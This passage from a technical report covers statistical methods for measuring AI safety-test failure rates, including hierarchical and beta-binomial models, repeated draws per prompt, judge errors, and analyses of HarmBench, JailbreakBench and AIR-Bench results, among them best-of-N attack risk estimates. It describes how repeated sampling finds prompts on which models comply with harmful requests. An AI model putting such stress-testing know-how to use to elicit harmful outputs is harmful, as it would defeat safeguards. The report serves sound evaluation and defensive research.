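No simple formula gives the posterior of the three-level model, so software draws a large sample from it by *Markov chain Monte Carlo*. A chain moves step by step through possible values of μ, τ, σ and all the effects, spending time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends four separate chains. Each takes 2,000 warm-up steps, which the analyst discards, and then 2,000 to 4,000 steps that form the sample.

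If the chains have worked, they agree with each other, and R-hat, a statistic that compares them, should be close to 1. The software also reports divergences, steps at which its numerical approximation broke down, and there should be almost none. Divergences are especially likely when τ may be near zero, because the category effects then have to fit into a tiny range. Luettgau and colleagues reduce this problem by writing each effect as a standard deviation times a standard normal variable, so the chain samples values on a stable scale.

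The analyst can use the sample to put an interval around a variance share. Each step of a chain contains a value for every parameter, so the analyst can compute τ²/(τ² + σ²) at every step and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. To get the share on the probability scale, the analyst converts the log-odds at each step to failure rates and applies the law of total variance to them.

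Estimating each prompt's rate first and then taking the variance of the estimates misstates how much the true rates vary. In the example with ten draws per prompt and rates that follow Beta(0.05, 4.95), the variance of the raw proportions averages 1.5 times the true rate variance because it includes chance differences. The variance of the shrunken estimates is only two thirds of the true value. Computing the variance at every step avoids both errors if the model is right.

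To check the model, the analyst uses it to simulate new data sets and compares them with the real one. The analyst can compare the number of prompts that never fail, the number that always fail, and the highest failure rate in any category. For example, a model with normally distributed prompt effects might simulate too few prompts that never fail or always fail. Luettgau and colleagues also recommend simulating from the priors alone before fitting, which would reveal problems with a prior like the one with a standard deviation of 10.

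### What recent studies have modeled

Most published applications measure capabilities, such as coding, and so deal with success rates far from zero. Luettgau and colleagues, for example, estimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate at 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A simple average over all the answers would be about 78%, because most of the questions tested reasoning. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance was instead midway between the two domains. A second example added GPT-4o and split each domain into two benchmarks. Both examples used one response per question and counted successes by domain or benchmark, so neither could separate differences between questions from chance.

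Their third example comes closer to the three-level model. Four AI models attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for assistants that use tools, with ten attempts per task in each setting. On most tasks, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. A beta-binomial version of the statistical model predicted such data better than a plain binomial one. The beta-binomial version included effects for individual tasks and for three levels of difficulty, but not for subjects. It split the differences between tasks into a task effect shared by all the AI models and a beta distribution for each combination of task, AI model and setting. To get a within-category share, an analyst would have to add these two parts.

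The priors in these examples would need changing for rare failures. The overall level has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts the typical rate between 12% and 88% with 95% probability. A failure rate of 1% would be 4.6 standard deviations from the center. In the first example, the standard deviation between domains, τ, has a half-normal prior with a scale of only 0.1. The two domain estimates are 1.8 apart in log-odds, which gives a sample standard deviation of about 1.3, but with this prior the most probable value of τ is roughly 0.35. The prior hardly affects the domain estimates, because they are based on thousands of answers, but a variance share calculated from τ would mostly reflect the prior.

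*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents HIP-LLM, a method that addresses the choice of prior by running the analysis under many priors within a chosen range and reporting the highest and lowest results. It uses beta distributions shared by benchmarks in the same domain and treats different domains as independent. It has no level below the benchmark for individual prompts.

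HIP-LLM also weights the benchmarks by how often users are expected to bring each kind of task. GPT-4o answered 91% of questions correctly on one reading benchmark and 55% on another, so its score for the whole domain would drop from about 87% to 59% if the harder questions rose from a tenth of the total to nine tenths. The method also estimates the probability that a run of future tasks will contain no failures. With the Beta(1, 99) prior, the prompt that passed 100 draws has a 67% probability of passing another 100, whereas its raw failure rate of zero would imply 100%.

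Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also tested several methods on simulated data with a known success rate of 58.6%. With 100 to 1,000 observations per group and the correct usage weights, the pooled HiBayES estimate was off by 1.1 percentage points, while separate estimates with uniform priors were off by 0.8. They conclude that pooling can add bias when data are scarce, but the evidence is thin because the error margins were around 3 points and each domain had only two groups for estimating a shared prior. There must also be a mistake in the results for larger samples, because in two of the three scenarios the medians reported for HIP-LLM lie below the lower end of its own 90% interval.

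In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) modelled safety failures without pooling data across prompts, giving each prompt its own beta prior. They sent GPT-4o mini 100 harmful prompts from the benchmark JailbreakBench many times. The model refused most of the prompts over 95% of the time, but there was a 0.9 probability that it refused at least one of them less than 2% of the time. They also tested using the posterior to choose which prompt to send next. This was no better than going through the prompts in order for counting those with a refusal rate above 95%, but it needed 54–84% fewer draws for thresholds of 80% or less.

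Giving each prompt a separate prior is risky when estimating the highest failure rate among the prompts. Suppose a tester takes 20 draws from each of 100 prompts and sees no failures in the 2,000 draws. With a separate uniform prior for each prompt, the posterior median for the highest failure rate is 21%. With a separate Beta(1, 99) prior for each, it is 4%. The uniform prior gives the higher figure because it leaves each prompt a small chance of a large failure rate, and those chances add up over 100 prompts. In a hierarchical model, the passes on other prompts would count as evidence that high rates are unusual. Kher and colleagues list this kind of pooling across prompts as future work.

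Other researchers have used the beta-binomial model to handle *overdispersion*, where counts vary more than a binomial model predicts. *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, a paper by Buran and Čadek for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, starts from the *Rasch model* used in educational testing, which sets the log-odds of success equal to the test-taker's ability minus the task's difficulty. Adding a beta distribution with one parameter for overdispersion made the model fit much better on a mathematics competition and a benchmark for tool-using agents. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, but standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty.

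*HoF-Bench* (2026) reports a similar result for AI systems that search for known software vulnerabilities. The beta-binomial version beat the binomial one by 155 points on a measure of predictive accuracy, with a standard error of 21. This advantage could arise even if repeated attempts don't influence each other. In a Rasch model, a system that is better overall is better on every task, so a system with an unusual weakness on one task will fail there more consistently than the model predicts. The beta distribution allows for such mismatches. In safety testing, they occur when a generally safe AI system has a particular weakness.

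Repeated labels from a judge can be correlated in the same way, since a judge that mislabels a response once will probably mislabel it again. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), binomial intervals for the rate at which judges wrongly accept an answer excluded the rate computed from human labels in all 42 settings. Beta-binomial intervals contained it in about 90% of settings on the easier benchmark and 57% on the harder one. Repeated labels from the same judge therefore add less information than independent labels would, and the beta-binomial model only partly corrects for this.

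None of these studies combines subject categories, prompts and repeated draws for safety failures, as the table shows.

| Study | Groups of prompts | Individual prompts or tasks | Repeated draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues, coding and reasoning | Domains and benchmarks | No | No |
| Luettgau and colleagues, GAIA | Difficulty levels | Yes | Yes |
| Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues | Domains and benchmarks | No | No |
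| Kher and colleagues | No | Yes, without pooling | Yes |
| Buran and Čadek | No | Yes | Yes |
| *HoF-Bench* | No | Yes | Yes |

### Older uses in medicine and engineering

Drug researchers met the same problem earlier, because a clinical trial may record dozens of possible side effects, most of them rare, and some will be more common in the treated group by chance. *Accounting for multiplicities in assessing drug safety* (Berry and Berry, 2004) groups side effects by the body system they affect and models them at three levels: the side effect, the body system and the collection of all body systems. If several side effects in one body system are more common in treated patients, the model gives each a higher probability of being a real effect of the drug than if they were scattered over different systems.

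In *Bayesian hierarchical modeling for detecting safety signals in clinical trials*, Xia, Ma and Carlin extended the method to account for how long each patient was observed. They value such models partly because the models moderate extreme results that are probably due to chance.

Nuclear engineers have to estimate how often safety equipment fails when it is needed, though a single plant may have seen few failures or none. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook on parameter estimation, NUREG/CR-6823, uses beta priors for such failures and hierarchical models to combine data from different plants.

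### When shrinkage hides a dangerous category

Pooling assumes that the groups are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing the results, the analyst knows nothing that would make one group more likely to fail than another. Doctors have biological reasons to expect related side effects within one body system, but there is less reason to expect related failures within a safety category. Developers train models more heavily on some subjects than on others, and a benchmark may mix single requests with long conversations, where failure rates can be far higher. One weakness can also affect several categories, like the academic pretext in Anthropic's tests. Some analysts therefore group prompts differently. Llewellyn and Gray's *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* groups them by how similar their text is.

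If the assumption is wrong, shrinkage can make the estimated failure rate far too low in the category that matters most. Suppose that data from 19 safe categories give a prior of Beta(1, 99) for category failure rates, and a twentieth category has 4 failures in 20 draws, each from a different prompt. The raw rate is 20%, but the posterior mean is 5/120, or 4.2%, and the 95% interval ends at about 8%. If the true rate is 20%, the model has seriously underestimated it, with a narrow interval that excludes it.

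More data would correct this, since the estimate would be 18% after 200 failures in 1,000 such draws. Checking the model against the data would also reveal the problem at 20 draws, because under this prior the chance of four or more failures in one category is about 1 in 1,600. Even among benchmarks with 20 categories, only about 1% should contain such a result. An analyst would notice it by comparing each category with a prediction based on the others, but might miss it by reading only the shrunken estimates.

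A prior with heavier tails builds this doubt into the model. Suppose the analyst gives each category a 95% chance of coming from Beta(1, 99) and a 5% chance of coming from Beta(1, 4), which has a mean of 20%. After 4 failures in 20 draws, the probability that the category came from Beta(1, 4) rises to 90%, and the estimated failure rate is 18%. For a category with no failures in 20 draws, the heavier tail raises the estimate only slightly, from 0.83% to 0.87%. In the log-odds model, replacing the normal distribution of category effects with a Student's t distribution has a similar effect. But data from only a few categories contain little information about the tails, so the analyst has to set them mostly by assumption.

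Predictors help if the analyst knows in advance why some groups might have higher failure rates. The model can include conversation length, language or the use of a fictional frame as terms in the log-odds, so that each group's estimate shrinks towards the average of similar groups. Suppose an AI fails once in 20 draws from a category of long conversations. The estimated failure rate is 1.7% with a Beta(1, 99) prior based on single requests, but 8% with a Beta(1, 4) prior based on other long conversations.

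Adding predictors also changes what the variance shares mean. Once the model accounts for conversation length, τ measures only the differences between categories that length does not explain, and σ measures only the unexplained differences between prompts. If the long conversations are all in a few categories, the categories' share may drop sharply even though their failure rates differ as much as before. To determine whether failure rates vary more within categories or between them, the analyst has to compute the shares from the full failure rates, including the part the predictors explain.

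## What can a few responses per prompt reveal?

A hierarchical model can divide the variance among its sources only if the data contain information about each one. With one response per prompt, a tester can estimate a category's failure rate but not how much the failure rate varies from prompt to prompt within the category.

### One draw per prompt

Suppose every prompt in one category fails 1% of the time, while in a second category 1% of the prompts always fail and the rest never do. A tester picks 1,000 prompts at random from each category and sends each prompt once. Each response from the first category has a 1% chance of failing. So does each response from the second, because the tester has a 1% chance of picking a prompt that always fails. The number of failures therefore follows the same distribution in both categories, with a mean of 10, and the tester can't tell the categories apart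 by any calculation on the results.

The same argument works for any spread of rates. If the prompt failure rates average m, a draw from a randomly chosen prompt fails with probability m. A draw can only pass or fail, so m determines its distribution, and the variance of the rates has no effect on the data.

In the earlier example with ten categories, one draw per prompt would let a tester estimate the ten category rates and the variance between them. The variance within categories could still be anything from zero, if all prompts in a category share one rate, to 0.01366, if every prompt either always or never fails. Even if the tester knew the category rates exactly, the data would fit any within-category share of the variance from 0% to 99%.

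Statistical software will still produce an estimate of σ. In the log-odds model, an average failure rate of 1% could mean that σ is zero and every prompt fails 1% of the time, or that σ is 2 and the median prompt fails about 0.17% of the time. With one draw per prompt, the data cannot distinguish these cases, so the estimate depends on the prior on σ or the assumed shape of the distributions, and a narrow posterior interval would only reflect those assumptions.

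In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for a fixed set of tasks with several planned runs each. They compare sets in which all runs of a task agree with sets in which about half of each task's runs succeed. After one run per task, the two kinds of set can look identical. If all runs of each task agree, the average over single runs is exactly right, but a valid confidence interval must still be wide because the evaluator can't rule out the other kind of set.

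### What more draws add

A second draw from each prompt separates the two categories. If all 1,000 prompts fail 1% of the time, about 20 will fail exactly once in two draws, and there is only a 10% chance that any will fail twice. If 1% of the prompts always fail and the rest never do, about 10 will fail twice and none will fail exactly once.

The probability that a prompt fails twice in two draws is p², so double failures measure the average squared rate. For a prompt with x failures in t draws, an unbiased estimate of p² is

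x(x − 1)/[t(t − 1)]

If a prompt fails in x of t draws, there are t(t − 1) ordered pairs of different draws, and both draws failed in x(x − 1) of them. Each pair had probability p² of failing together, so the fraction x(x − 1)/(t(t − 1)) equals p² on average. With five draws, a prompt with one failure contributes 0, one with two failures contributes 0.1, and one with five contributes 1.

Squaring the raw failure rate instead would give p² + p(1 − p)/t on average. For a prompt that fails 1% of the time, with five draws, this is about 21 times p². The analyst can estimate the variance of the rates by averaging the unbiased estimates of p² and subtracting the square of the mean rate. In small categories, the squared mean needs a similar correction, so the analyst can multiply the raw rates of different prompts instead of squaring their average.

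*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) illustrates the idea with coins. If someone flips many coins twice each and gets heads-heads, tails-tails, heads-tails and tails-heads about equally often, almost all the coins must be close to fair, because biased coins would produce more matching pairs. The combined results show how much the coins differ, even though two flips give very little information about any one coin.

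The average of p is called the first moment of the rate distribution, the average of p² the second, and so on. With t draws per prompt, only the first t moments affect the data. The probability of k failures is proportional to the average of pᵏ(1 − p)ᵗ⁻ᵏ, which expands into powers of p no higher than t. Two distributions that share their first t moments therefore give each failure count the same probability, and testing more prompts cannot distinguish them.

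This result is much older than language models. The psychologist Frederic Lord studied how to recover the distribution of students' true abilities from the number of questions they answered correctly. *Estimating True-Score Distributions in Psychological Testing (An Empirical Bayes Estimation Problem)* (Lord, 1967; published as a journal article in 1969) showed that a test with n questions determines only the first n moments of this distribution, even with infinitely many students.

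Two draws per prompt cannot distinguish benchmarks whose per-prompt failure rates have the same first two moments. In the ten-category benchmark, 2.8% of prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail. Suppose that in another benchmark 0.47% of prompts always fail, 3.73% fail a quarter of the time and the rest never fail. The first two moments are 0.014 and 0.007 in both benchmarks. Three draws can distinguish them in principle, but the difference is small. Out of 1,000 prompts, about 3.5 would fail all three draws in the original benchmark and 5.3 in the other.

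Both benchmarks have the same rate variance because it depends only on the first two moments, which they share. Two draws per prompt are therefore enough, given enough prompts, to estimate the within-category share, but not to count the prompts that always fail or to find the highest failure rate. A beta-binomial model fitted to two draws per prompt will give figures for both, but those figures come from the assumed beta shape. No finite number of draws can show how many prompts never fail, since a prompt with a small enough failure rate will look the same.

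Lord's solution was to assume that the distribution is smooth. When he looked for a distribution that exactly matched the scores of 3,135 students on a 15-question test, the result swung wildly and included negative frequencies, which are impossible. Smoothness is plausible for student ability, but it is harder to defend for safety failures if most prompts almost never produce a failure and a few often do, because the distribution then has a sharp spike near zero.

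Tian and colleagues estimate the distribution from its moments without assuming a smooth shape. They measure error as the average distance the estimated rates would have to move to match the true ones. With t responses per prompt and enough prompts, their error shrinks in proportion to 1/t, whereas the error of the raw proportions shrinks only as 1/√t. They tested the method on delays for 25,156 airline flights with at least 50 records each, and six records per flight were enough to recover the distribution closely. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) studies the alternative of choosing the distribution that makes the observed counts most probable.

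These error guarantees are less useful for rare failures. With five draws, every method has a worst-case error of at least 5 percentage points. But if failures average 1%, guessing that every prompt fails 1% of the time would never be off by more than 2 points on this measure. An estimate can therefore have a small error in percentage points and still miss the few prompts that produce most failures.

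Studies of how many draws are "enough" often don't test whether a few draws catch occasional failures. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models 20 times each, varying the temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single draw matched the prompt's most common label 92.5% of the time, three draws 95.1% and ten draws 97.8%. But a prompt that fails in 2 of 20 draws usually has "refuse" as its most common label, so a single refusal counts as a match even though it misses the failures. Broadwater and Broadwater's runs of 5 and 150 draws per prompt on AIR-Bench are more informative about such prompts.

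### The design effect

Repeated draws reveal prompt variance but add less information about the average failure rate than draws from new prompts. Let B be the variance of prompt failure rates and W the average variance of draws from one prompt. With N prompts and t draws each, the variance of the estimated overall rate is

B/N + W/(Nt)

Extra draws per prompt reduce only the second term. If all Nt draws came from different prompts, the variance would be (B + W)/(Nt). Dividing the variance with t draws per prompt by this one gives the design effect introduced earlier, 1 + (t − 1)r, where r = B/(B + W) is the intraclass correlation of draws from one prompt.

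At r = 0.5, 20 prompts with five draws each carry as much information as about 33 independent draws. Unlimited draws per prompt would raise that number only to 40.

All of this assumes that repeated draws are independent given the prompt's failure rate. Caching can easily break that assumption. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a study of judges that score the quality of answers from 0 to 5, 99.8% of the repeated judgments were initially byte-identical because the service relaying the requests was returning stored replies. A safety tester with the same problem would see every prompt fail on all its draws or none, and would conclude that repeated responses contribute no variance.

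### More prompts or more draws?

In the ten-category example, the variance in failure rates between prompts within categories is 0.00666, and the variance between repeated responses to the same prompt is 0.00700. The tester can use the formula above to compare designs with a budget of 1,000 draws. The last column of the table uses the unbiased estimate of p² and treats the prompts as a random sample.

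| Design | Standard error of the overall failure rate | Standard error of the rate variance, relative to its true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, 1 draw each | 0.37 points | no estimate possible |
| 500 prompts, 2 draws each | 0.45 points | 53% |
| 333 prompts, 3 draws each | 0.52 points | 53% |
| 200 prompts, 5 draws each | 0.63 points | 57% |
| 100 prompts, 10 draws each | 0.86 points | 69% |

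One response per prompt gives the best estimate of the average failure rate, but it cannot separate differences between prompts from randomness between responses to the same prompt. Two or three responses per prompt give the best estimate of the variance in failure rates across prompts, but its standard error is still about half the true value, because the estimate depends on a handful of prompts that produce more than one failure. Reducing the standard error to 17% of the true value would take 10,000 responses in total. If the failing prompts produced failures less than half the time, the best number of responses per prompt would be higher.

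The best number of draws per prompt also depends on the cost of writing prompts. If a new prompt costs as much as c draws, the best number for estimating the average is √(cW/B). In this example that is close to √c, so a tester whose prompts each cost 25 times as much as a draw should take about five draws per prompt.

Messing tested the trade-off on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with known answers. One strategy was to ask each question three times, and the other was to use the budget on new questions before repeating any. The first strategy produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large. MMLU measures knowledge and its questions differ greatly in difficulty, so the gap may be larger or smaller on safety tests.

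Repeated draws help more when a tester compares two models on the same prompts, because the difficulty shared by both models cancels out. Wang estimates that if two models each solve about half of the 164 problems in the HumanEval coding benchmark, their scores must differ by about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant when the analyst ignores the pairing. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging repeated responses as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

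The choice also depends on whether the tester wants to know about the benchmark or about similar requests in general. If the 1,000 prompts are the only ones of interest, testing all of them leaves no uncertainty from the choice of prompts. The standard error with one draw each is then 0.26 points instead of 0.37, and only more draws per prompt can reduce it further. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives the intermediate case, in which a tester samples part of a fixed benchmark. With 200 of the 1,000 prompts and five draws each, its approach gives a standard error of 0.58 points, so broad coverage is still better for estimating the average.

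### Two-stage designs

A tester who wants both the average and the split can test every prompt once and repeat only some of them. Cheng and colleagues choose the repeats at random before seeing any results. They tried this on recorded answers to 880 coding tasks from 16 model configurations, using one run per task and a second run for 220 of them. Their method uses the number of disagreements between paired runs to narrow the confidence interval for the average. In 15 of the 16 configurations, its intervals were narrower than those from 1,100 runs chosen at random, with a median reduction of 31%. The method depends on tasks having short runs and consistent outcomes. In tests where one run could include two attempts by an agent, its intervals were narrower in only 6 of 144 comparisons.

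When failures are rare, random repeats mostly go to prompts that never fail. In the ten-category example, if 250 of the 1,000 prompts were repeated, fewer than two would fail both times on average. Repeating the prompts that failed is more efficient. About 14 prompts would fail on their first draw, and ten more draws from each would take only 140 draws.

If every prompt had a failure rate of 1.4%, about two of those 140 draws would fail. In the example, where failing prompts fail half the time, about 70 would. A prompt with rate p enters the second stage with probability p and then fails each new draw with probability p, so multiplying the first-stage failure rate by the failure rate of the new draws estimates the average of p², here 0.014 × 0.5 = 0.007. The standard error of the rate variance would be about 27% of the true variance, half that of the best single-stage design in the table.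 The standard error of the overall rate would still be 0.37 percentage points.

The analyst must exclude the first draws when calculating the second-stage failure rate, because the tester selected those prompts for having failed. The overall rate must come from the first stage alone or from a calculation that allows for the selection. Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantee does not cover repeats chosen based on earlier results. The design also misses some prompts that often fail, since half of those that fail 50% of the time will pass their first draw. Most categories have only one or two first-stage failures, so the design gives a useful estimate of the variance within categories only when the analyst pools the data across them.

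More flexible methods, such as the one Kher and colleagues use, choose the next prompt after each draw. This can leave many prompts untested for a long time. On the 100 prompts of JailbreakBench, their method had tried only 26% after 100 draws and needed up to 400 draws to try them all. Until a prompt is tested, its estimate comes entirely from the prior. A tester can avoid this by drawing one response to every prompt before the method starts choosing.

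### When the judge is wrong

The calculations so far assume that the judge labels every draw correctly. Suppose instead that 0.1% of draws fail, and the judge flags all of them but also flags 1% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 draws, it flags 100 failures and 999 safe responses. Only 9% of the flagged draws are failures, and the measured failure rate is 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

The analyst can subtract the false flags only if they know the false-flag rate very precisely, because a small error in that rate can be as large as the true failure rate. To estimate the false-flag rate with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, half the true failure rate in this example, people would have to check about 40,000 safe responses. Checking the 1,099 flagged draws takes far less work and removes the false flags directly, although it cannot find failures that the judge missed.

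The effect of judge errors on the variance split depends on whether they recur on the same prompts. If the judge flags each safe response independently with a probability of 1%, every prompt's measured rate rises by about one percentage point and the differences between prompts barely change. But a judge may flag every response to certain prompts, perhaps because the model's refusals repeat alarming words from the request. If this happens on 1% of the safe prompts, the data look the same as if those prompts always failed. Sampling more responses will only make the false difference look more certain, and if the affected prompts share a subject, their category will look worse too.

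Larsen's data separate some of these errors from the model's own randomness. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave byte-identical responses to 154 of the prompts in all five runs, yet the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave mixed labels for 9 of them. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical responses to 643 prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels for only 1. The judge's inconsistency therefore depended on which model's responses it was labelling.

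Disagreement between judges was much larger. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B both labelled about 35,000 responses from the two models. Haiku labelled 8.3% as full compliance with the harmful request, and Llama labelled 5.6%. They agreed on 89% of all labels, but most of those were refusals. Llama gave the same label to just under half of the responses that Haiku labelled as compliance.

Asking the same judge again does little to correct recurring errors. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, seven open models each judged answers to reasoning questions ten times. On the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between a judge's repeated labels for one answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, after separating right answers from wrong ones. By the design-effect formula, ten labels were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81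 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to no more than two.

Human labels helped much more. For the judges worst at telling right answers from wrong ones, having people check 5% of the answers reduced the average error in the estimated share of right answers from 29 percentage points to 3. The researchers chose the checked answers to match the true mix of right and wrong. A tester could not do this in practice, so a random sample would help somewhat less.

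Adding prompts cannot remove a judge's bias for or against a particular model. Anand measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably judges distinguish AI systems on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions. Under the benchmark's own scoring rules, two judges with 30 questions and one judge with 77 both had a reliability of 0.75, but a single judge would not reach 0.80 with any number of questions.

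### Judge wording on HarmBench

HarmBench is a safety benchmark with 400 harmful requests in seven categories. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) collected one response from each of six models to every request and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the responses under 12 sets of instructions. All 12 used the same definition of harm. Some asked the judge to assess each claim in the response and others the response as a whole, and some told it to act as an expert.

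DeepSeek V3's measured failure rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the 12 versions, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 percentage points. Most of the variation came from superficial wording. DeepSeek's rate differed by up to 20.1 points even among instructions that had the same structure and either all used an expert role or all omitted it.

| Category | Requests | Average failure rate | Range across the 12 instructions |
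|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 17.5% | 39.6 points |
| Misinformation | 65 | 7.3% | 5.4 points |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 5.5% | 4.3 points |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 15.0% | 3.5 points |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 3.4% | 3.1 points |
| General harm | 22 | 0.8% | 1.6 points |
| Harassment | 25 | 0.0% | 0.0 points |

On average, copyright has only a slightly higher failure rate than cybercrime. Under the strictest wording of the judge's instructions, however, its rate must be at least 39.6%, more than twice the highest rate in any other category. Changing only those instructions could therefore make the measured variance between categories much larger, even with the same responses.

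Copyright requests also had the least stable outcomes in Larsen's study, which took 385 of its prompts from HarmBench. Larsen sorted the prompts into categories by keyword and counted a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 draws had the same label. 89% of the copyright prompts were unstable, compared with none of the 15 on self-harm. Zhang suggests that people can reasonably disagree about whether a response such as a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. If so, some of the variation between draws comes from an unclear rule and would persist with a better judge.

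None of the 150 harassment responses failed under any wording, but with so few responses, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2% by the rule of three. The paper's results by category and by model are also inconsistent. The category averages, weighted by the number of requests, imply an overall failure rate of 9.4%, while the results by model average 12.2%. The excluded judgments, 4.6% of the total, are too few to explain this gap unless they were very unevenly distributed.

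Zhang had no human labels, so the study shows how much the instructions disagree but not which are right. With one response per prompt, it also can't separate differences between prompts from chance. In a small sample from AILuminate, Messing had several judges label each response repeatedly and found that the choice of judge was the largest source of variance. Testers can check for judge effects without new draws from the model under test by saving its responses and relabelling them with another judge or different instructions. In a two-stage design, they can also read the responses from the few prompts that repeatedly produce failures, where a recurring judge error would most distort the estimated split.

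## How much do failure rates differ from prompt to prompt?

Broadwater and Broadwater provide the fullest repeated-draw data for a complete safety benchmark, having tested two models on all 5,694 AIR-Bench prompts. Increasing the draws per prompt from five to 150 hardly changed the overall failure rates. Qwen 2.5 7B failed 7.50% of the time with five draws and 7.54% with 150, while Gemma 3n E4B failed 0.63% of the time with both. But the number of prompts with at least one failure doubled for Qwen, from 771 to 1,554, and more than tripled for Gemma, from 84 to 290. Five draws per prompt were therefore far too few to find all the prompts on which each model fails, though they were enough to measure its overall failure rate.

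Both runs used a temperature of 0.2. The long run did not include the short one, and fewer than 1% of the short run's responses were identical to their counterparts in the long run, so stored replies can't explain the agreement between the failure rates.

The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. In the check against a human scorer, its precision was 81% and its recall 76%. These percentages correspond to 90 flagged responses, 73 of which the human also considered failures, and 110 passed responses, 23 of which the human considered failures. The check shows that the judge makes many errors in both directions, but its error rates in this sample can't be used to correct the benchmark's failure rates, because it flagged nearly half of the sample and less than 8% of either model's responses in the benchmark runs.

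### What the counts imply

The estimates below use the published totals but do not appear in the paper. If every prompt had Qwen's average failure rate of 7.5%, each would pass all five draws with a probability of 0.925⁵, or 68%, and about 1,840 prompts would fail at least once. Only 771 did, so the same number of failures came from far fewer prompts.

The beta-binomial model can describe this concentration, with its two parameters, a and b, chosen to match both the failure rate and the number of failing prompts in the five-draw run. For Qwen, this gives a = 0.044 and b = 0.546. The intraclass correlation of two draws from the same prompt is 1/(a + b + 1), or 0.63, so differences between prompts account for about 63% of the outcome variance, and variation among repeated responses to the same prompt accounts for the other 37%. The first draw from a random prompt has a 7.5% chance of failing.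 If it fails, the next draw from that prompt has a 66% chance of failing.

The standard deviation of the prompt failure rates is 21 percentage points, nearly three times their average. According to the fitted distribution, 70% of prompts fail less than once in a thousand draws. Fewer than 7% fail more than half the time, but those prompts produce about 70% of all failures.

This also explains why the overall rate barely moved while the number of failing prompts doubled. Under the fitted model, a prompt that has passed five draws has an expected failure rate of a/(a + b + 5), or 0.8%. Together, the 4,923 prompts in this group produce only about 9% of Qwen's failures, so they matter very little for estimating the average, although they matter a great deal for finding every weak point.

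For Gemma, the same method gives a = 0.007 and b = 1.08, with an intraclass correlation of 0.48. The standard deviation of its prompt failure rates is 5.5 percentage points, which is smaller than Qwen's but nearly nine times Gemma's average failure rate.

### Prompts that almost never fail

These fits used only the five-draw data, so the 150-draw run tests them. The table compares the measured number of failing prompts with predictions under three assumptions. The third is the log-odds model from earlier sections, without categories, fitted to the same two totals.

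| Assumed distribution of prompt failure rates | Qwen, prompts failing in 150 draws | Gemma, prompts failing in 150 draws |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 5,694 | 3,490 |
| Beta distribution | 1,460 | 210 |
| Normal distribution of log-odds | 1,800 | 330 |
| Measured | 1,554 | 290 |

Prompts do not all fail at the same rate. The beta model predicts the number of failing prompts to within about 6% for Qwen but predicts far too few for Gemma, while the log-odds model predicts too many for both. The two models nearly agree on the intraclass correlation, which is 0.65 for Qwen and 0.52 for Gemma under the log-odds model and 0.63 and 0.48 under the beta model. Most of the variance comes from prompts that fail often, and five draws per prompt provide plenty of information about those. The models disagree about prompts that fail once in hundreds or thousands of draws, because five draws provide little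 information about such low rates and the estimates depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution.

Another result suggests that Gemma has more of these rarely failing prompts than the beta distribution predicts. Of the 84 prompts that failed in its short run, eight never failed in the long run. The beta fit predicts about one such prompt, and the log-odds fit predicts about four. For Qwen, the count was seven, and the beta fit predicts six.

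Some of Gemma's rare failures may be judge errors. If GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, it would add about 85 failures to Gemma's 854,100 draws, nearly all on prompts that otherwise passed. That is roughly the difference between 210 and 290. Those 85 would be less than 2% of the flagged responses, whereas the human scorer disagreed with about 19% of the flags in the sample. A tester could find out by reading the responses from prompts that failed only once.

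The beta distribution also leads to a simple rule for how the number of failing prompts grows. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, show that for large N the share of prompts with no failure in N draws is approximately

C × N⁻ᵃ

where C is a constant that depends on a and b. A prompt is likely to pass N draws only if its failure rate is below about 1/N, and the share of a beta distribution below 1/N is roughly proportional to (1/N)ᵃ. A larger a therefore means that the failure-free group shrinks faster. (The paper states the opposite in one passage, but its formula is clear.) With Qwen's a of 0.044, doubling the number of draws removes only 3% of the failure-free group. By 10,000 draws, the rule predicts that 38% of the AIR-Bench prompts would have failed at least once, compared with 27% measured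 at 150 draws.

Feng and colleagues tested the rule on 159 requests from HarmBench, using Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, three automated attack methods and two judges. They fitted the beta-binomial model to 100 attempts per request and predicted the share of requests that would fail at least once in 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. Predictions based on each request's raw failure rate were off by 12 points on average, because they assume that a request with no failures in 100 attempts can never fail.

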